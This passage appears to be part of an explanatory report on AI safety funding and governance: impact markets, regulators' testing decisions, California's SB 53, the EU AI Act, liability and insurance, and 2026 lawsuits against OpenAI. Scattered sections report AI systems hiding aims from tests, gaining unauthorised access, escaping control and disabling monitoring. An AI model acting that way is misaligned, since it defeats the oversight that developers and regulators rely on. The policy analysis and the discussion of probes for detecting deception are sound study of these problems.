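The price of a certificate cannot fall below zero, so investors don't pay for the harm a project does. Suppose a $100,000 project has a 50% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $3 million of harm. On average it does a net $1 million of harm. But if a later buyer would pay $1 million for the good result, the certificate is worth $500,000 on average, and an investor who cares only about profit will want to fund the project. A researcher could also publish several risky ideas under different names and sell a certificate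 only for the one that turned out well.

The main proposed fix is for buyers to pay no more than a project seemed worth before anyone knew the result. In the example, they would pay nothing even if the project succeeded. This works only if every later buyer follows the rule. A speculator needs just one buyer who rates the gamble more favorably, so the most optimistic buyer sets the price.

Other proposals would let people bet against certificates, have experts vet the ones a market lists, or begin with charitable buyers who say publicly what they won't pay for. These would probably discourage some bad projects, but they cannot bind a rich buyer who arrives years later. Ordinary grants have a milder version of the problem. Donors aren't charged for the harm their grantees do either, but they usually care about it, while investors may not.

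### What the trials achieved

Investors need a reliable buyer, and buyers have been hard to find. One team spent about two years trying to start a market with chained payments for AI safety. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had been a major funder of this kind of work, and after it collapsed, the team could not find any more buyers.

Manifund has run a small impact market. Weinberg explains that the organisers asked the final buyers to price the research like an ordinary grant, adjusted for the probability of success, so the buyers did not have to estimate its true value. Presumably, a project that deserved $100,000 when it had a 20% chance of success would deserve $500,000 once it had succeeded. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists impact markets and retroactive funding among many experiments, but still calls the best way to allocate money to public goods "an unsolved problem".

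A version without private profit has lasted longer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a charitable funder, gives selected people, called speculators, budgets for making quick grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that these grants are evaluated in a later funding round, and each speculator's budget then grows or shrinks accordingly. The speculators' combined budget was about $4 million when SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* appeared, and roughly $20 million, shared among about 40 speculators, by February 2025. Lightspeed Grants used a similar system.

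Speculators can earn only more money to give away, and they lose influence if they choose badly, so the scheme has little appeal for people who want to get rich from a harmful gamble. But it rewards grants that impress evaluators in a later round, who may be wrong about the grants' long-run value.

A commenter on Manifund's article about Timaeus suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a large one later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the second grant would repay the first. Small funders now often hold back when they expect a large one to fund a project, so the project has to wait. Repayment would give them a reason to fund it first, but it would also discourage them from funding good projects that the large funder is likely to reject.

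## Should regulators decide early or make developers pay later?

A funder who chooses the wrong project wastes money and time, but a regulator who makes the wrong decision either exposes people to harm from an unsafe AI system or denies them the benefits of a safe one. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if that evidence is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the delay.

### When is another test worth the wait?

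Suppose a regulator can allow a release now, or wait for one more test and block the system if it fails. Waiting is worthwhile if

P(unsafe) × harm × detection power > cost of delay

The earlier example began with a 5% chance that a system was unsafe, which a clean test lowered to 2.3%. Suppose an unsafe system would do 1,000 units of harm, and delaying release for another test would do 10. Releasing the system immediately would then cause 23 units of harm on average. A test that catches half of unsafe systems would prevent 11.5 of those units, so the regulator should wait for it. If the test catches only a fifth, it would prevent 4.6, and the regulator should allow the release. The two options break even when the test catches just under 44% of unsafe systems.

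The value of waiting for a new test depends on how many unsafe systems it would catch among those that passed the old one. A model that behaved well because it detected the old test will probably detect a similar one too, so a regulator gains more by waiting for a different kind of test.

The rule leaves out false alarms, and counting them can reverse a close decision. If the better test also wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, and each false alarm adds a loss of 20 units, the average saving falls from 11.5 to about 9.5, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

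The answer also changes if the developer would notice the problem and withdraw the system after a tenth of the damage. The better test then saves only 1.15 units, so the regulator should allow the release and monitor the system closely. Even if withdrawal failed one time in five, the test would save only 3.2 units.

Now suppose the harm is an irreversible catastrophe of a million units, with a probability of 0.1%. A test that catches only 5% of unsafe systems prevents 50 units of harm on average, five times the cost of waiting. But a clean result would barely reduce the risk, leaving an average harm of about 950 units if the system is released. Unless the system's benefits exceed that, the regulator should not allow its release even after a clean result.

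Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Patients die while they wait for a drug, which is the main argument for accelerated approval, and an AI system might save lives too. A regulator has to include those lost benefits in the 10 units, along with the developer's lost sales.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

If the evidence is still incomplete when testing ends, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a safe system brings 50 units of benefit, while an unsafe one brings no benefit and causes 1,000 units of harm. Releasing the system is better on average than withholding it if the chance that it is unsafe is below 50/1,050, or about 4.8%.

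If regulators must show that a system is probably unsafe before they can block it, they cannot block one with a 40% chance of being unsafe. Releasing that system would bring an average of 30 units of benefit and 400 units of harm. If developers must instead show that the chance is below 0.1%, they cannot release a system with a 2.3% chance, even though its average benefit of 49 units is more than twice its average harm.

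The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence: the model, its training records and the logs of what it did. They also profit from the release, so if a regulator has to prove danger, a developer can gain by not looking for it. Anthropic did not discover Claude's unauthorised access of January 2026 until August, and an outside regulator would have been even less likely to find it. A developer can also usually release a system later, but some of the harms are permanent.

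But a strict burden of proof on developers could amount to a permanent ban, because nobody can prove that a model has no hidden aim. The people who would have benefited from a blocked system may never know what they lost. Rules written too early can also make everyone rely on poor tests, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Strict rules may already be limiting access to new models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released models there late or not at all, though regulation may not be the only reason.

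Both sides are partly right, and a rule can combine much of both positions. Developers should have to produce the evidence, because nobody else can, but the required level of confidence should depend on how severe and how reversible the harm would be. People may still disagree about how likely a system is to be dangerous before it is tested. Someone who started at 50% would block the system even after a clean test, while someone who started at 5% would release it on the same result.

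### What the law requires in late 2026

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to disclose their safety work but not to get permission before a release. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
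- publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If Anthropic's "very low" rating turned out to be wrong, that alone would not break the law. The exemption shortens the verification lag because a court can judge from documents whether a statement was reasonable, without waiting to learn whether it was true.

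The penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Only the state attorney general can sue for them.

The law's definitions also leave gaps. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations does not count. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

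The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so it may never start for a developer that doesn't search its logs. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require incident reports but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

SB 53 is weaker than an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed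 rules can. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, but the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw it and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

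The US federal government relies on early access. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

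In practice, the government has had more control than the order suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later that month, CNBC cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

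Officials finished the testing framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by mid-October. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objects that the large companies have read the rules while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy also makes a favourable review hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know which harms the government tests for or how often its tests would find a problem.

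### Do these laws assume evidence that nobody has?

In a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the new laws ask too much of current tests. Their argument has four steps:

1. Laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden aims, will not escape control and has only limited dangerous abilities.
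2. Independent evaluators mostly see only what a model says and does.
3. A model that hides an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without one.
4. That record therefore cannot verify that the aim is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, standards and similar documents seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's Article 55, but that checking the claims for SB 53 would require a kind of access that no independent evaluator has at scale.

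The third step is correct for a model that hides its aim perfectly, but many models don't. In *AuditBench*, ordinary chat alone was enough to identify the planted behaviour in more than a third of runs. A regulator using the decision rule needs only a probability, which such tests can lower. However, nobody knows whether the tests would work as well on aims that arose by accident.

The first step does not fit SB 53 very well. The law requires developers to describe how they assess risk and to summarise what they found, but it does not require them to show that a model has no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what would satisfy a law from what an outsider could check, and they concede that their ratings are partly a matter of judgement. They say that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, but SB 53 has penalties too. The more serious risk is that readers will assume someone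 has verified a "low risk" finding because it appears in a report the law requires.

As a remedy, they want evaluators to collect evidence from inside the model. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. A second is to alter parts of that activity to see which ones cause a behaviour. A third is to compare the model before and after safety training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If those rates held for whole models, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden aim from 5% to below 0.3%.

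That is a big assumption, because a probe trained on known examples of deception may miss a kind that nobody has seen. Seth and Sankarapu also cite the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, but the teams that succeeded had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the result doesn't show how much the internal evidence helped.

The paper proposes a trial in which an independent evaluator would repeat a developer's internal tests on secure computers and publish the result even if the tests failed. But the trial covers only claims that evaluators can decide with a set of test cases, such as a claim that the model refuses detailed help with biological weapons. The absence of a hidden aim is not obviously such a claim, so the trial could succeed completely without solving the paper's main problem.

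If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Governments could do this now by requiring developers to report what share of deliberately planted flaws their tests find. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden aims before release from behaviour alone. The reported figures would also help to settle the dispute, because without planted flaws nobody could tell how many hidden aims the evaluators had missed.

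Carnegie's report views SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The law builds on the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. Carnegie recommends that California do three more things.

The most important step is to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems. SB 53 makes developers describe their approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't make them hire any, so for now the law relies more on trust than on verification. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

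Carnegie also recommends that the government receive enough information about serious incidents, which would require closing gaps in the definition of a serious incident. Its remaining recommendation is to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Faster progress would make any safety finding go out of date sooner, yet SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks only once a year. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

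### Liability as a price on being wrong

Instead of deciding before a release, a government can let courts hold developers liable for the harm they cause. The court examines the safety claim years later, but the developer has a reason to consider the damages from the start. If the developer in the earlier example expects to pay for all the harm, it will choose to wait without an order from a regulator, because the better test costs 10 units and saves it 11.5 in damages.

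*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because they can choose the right precautions themselves. It can also be cheaper, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while regulators have to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably never face a suit.

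AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But this advantage is small for a model's hidden aims, because the developer doesn't know whether they exist either. In the same example, the other conditions favour liability even less.

| What the developer expects | Damages that the better test saves | Will it wait, at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| It will pay for all the harm | 11.5 | Yes |
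| It has assets of only 400 | 4.6 | No |
| Victims have a 50% chance of proving the cause | 5.75 | No |
| Claims arrive after 20 years, and it has a 5% chance of failing each year | 4.1 | No |
| All three problems together | 0.8 | No |

*The system has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe and would then do 1,000 units of harm. The test catches half of unsafe systems.*

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never come to court from those who come but cannot pay. Higher damages can help with the first group. If victims can prove their case only half the time, a court could double the award to 2,000 units and restore the incentive to wait. But doubling the award works only if the developer has 2,000 units, so it makes the problem of limited assets worse.

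Companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause are called *judgment-proof*. Shavell (2005) explains that they engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. Some companies make themselves judgment-proof on purpose, for example by borrowing heavily against their assets so that lenders get paid before victims. SB 53's harm threshold of $1 billion is twice the annual revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large.

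Asbestos litigation had all of these problems. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure. Lung cancer was harder to trace to asbestos because smoking also causes it. Many workers had handled several companies' products, which made it hard to tell whose product was responsible. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By the mid-1990s, the trust that took over its debts to victims was paying only 10% of the value of each claim.

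Asbestos lawsuits eventually revealed what companies had known, but only after most of the exposure had happened. In the 1970s, lawyers obtained letters from 1935 in which executives agreed to keep publicity about asbestosis to a minimum.

Causation could be even harder to prove for AI. If someone builds a weapon with a chatbot's help, the developer can argue that the same information was available elsewhere. A person who becomes isolated after months with an AI companion might have become isolated without it. A catastrophe could also be so large that no court is left to award damages.

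A developer's incentive to wait also depends heavily on the legal standard. Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for any harm its system causes. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court treated running the better test as reasonable care, a developer that ran it would owe nothing, so it would save all 23 units of expected damages instead of half. It would then need assets of only about 435 units to have a reason to wait, compared with 870 under strict liability. But a negligence standard requires a court to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult while experts still disagree about which tests work. People harmed by a careful developer's system would also receive no compensation.

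Shavell (1983), an earlier version of the 1984 paper, concludes that governments ought to directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. The same reasoning suggests using liability for ordinary AI failures that victims can trace and companies can afford. It also suggests that regulators should decide before release when the harm would be irreversible or more than the developer could pay for. Governments will need both approaches for many systems.

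### Insurance and bonds

A government can require insurance so that a developer with too few assets to pay damages still faces the full cost. If the insurer must cover all 1,000 units, a fair premium is 23 units without the better test and 11.5 with it. The developer saves 11.5 units by using the better test, so it will wait for it.

Insurance works only if the insurer checks whether the developer ran the test and knows how good the test is, because charging every developer the same premium removes the incentive to be careful. Insurers set car premiums using records of millions of accidents, but they have no such record for hidden aims. They would have to estimate the 2.3% like everyone else, though they would lose money if they guessed too low. A flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of customers at once and bankrupt the insurer. Insurers will therefore probably want to limit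 their cover or exclude catastrophes.

Developers with few assets have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover harm that bankruptcy would otherwise let them avoid paying for. A government could instead require them to own enough assets to pay for any harm they cause, an option Shavell also considers, but that would exclude some small companies whose products do more good than harm.

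With a bond, the developer deposits money in advance and loses it if a stated harm occurs. The money is still available if the company fails, which would have helped asbestos victims. But large bonds are expensive. If a developer could earn 10% a year elsewhere and the bond pays 5%, a bond of 1,000 units costs it 50 units a year, five times as much as the delay for a better test.

A smaller bond could back a narrower claim, such as one that no model will gain unauthorised access to an outside system within a year. A bond of 100 units would cost the developer five units. It would also give the developer a reason not to search its own logs, so someone else would have to search them.

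### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts have already begun to examine safety claims about AI. In October 2026, at least eight US states were suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

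Some of the evidence may be out of date, because all of the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and a watchdog group found that some of its protections do not work as intended. A verdict on the old version would not settle whether the new one is safer.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the same article, Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents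 had escaped, and then refused to give investigators the details. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other careful companies had the same problem, OpenAI could more easily argue that it took reasonable care, but that would not show that its safety statements were accurate.

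The deception claim shows how a court can test a safety statement without waiting for a catastrophe. The judge needs to know only whether OpenAI's statements matched what was happening in its tests, not how likely a disaster is. Bonta filed the suit about four months after the break-in, whereas asbestos victims often waited decades. A judgment could still take years, and a settlement might leave the question open. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media and brought new safety measures, but no verdict.

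Smalley reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on what a judge counted as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the judge counted each of 80 losses of control, and $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million users who saw a misleading statement.

Lawsuits of this kind may also make companies say less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary safety commitments. That may prevent some empty promises but could also discourage useful ones. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky.

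Suppose a search of old transcripts has a 50% chance of finding an incident, and disclosing an incident costs the developer 20 units in damages. If the developer searches and discloses what it finds, it pays 10 units on average. If it doesn't search, and outsiders discover only one incident in ten, it pays 1 unit on average. To make searching worthwhile, courts would have to award at least ten times the damages for an incident that the developer could have found and did not report.
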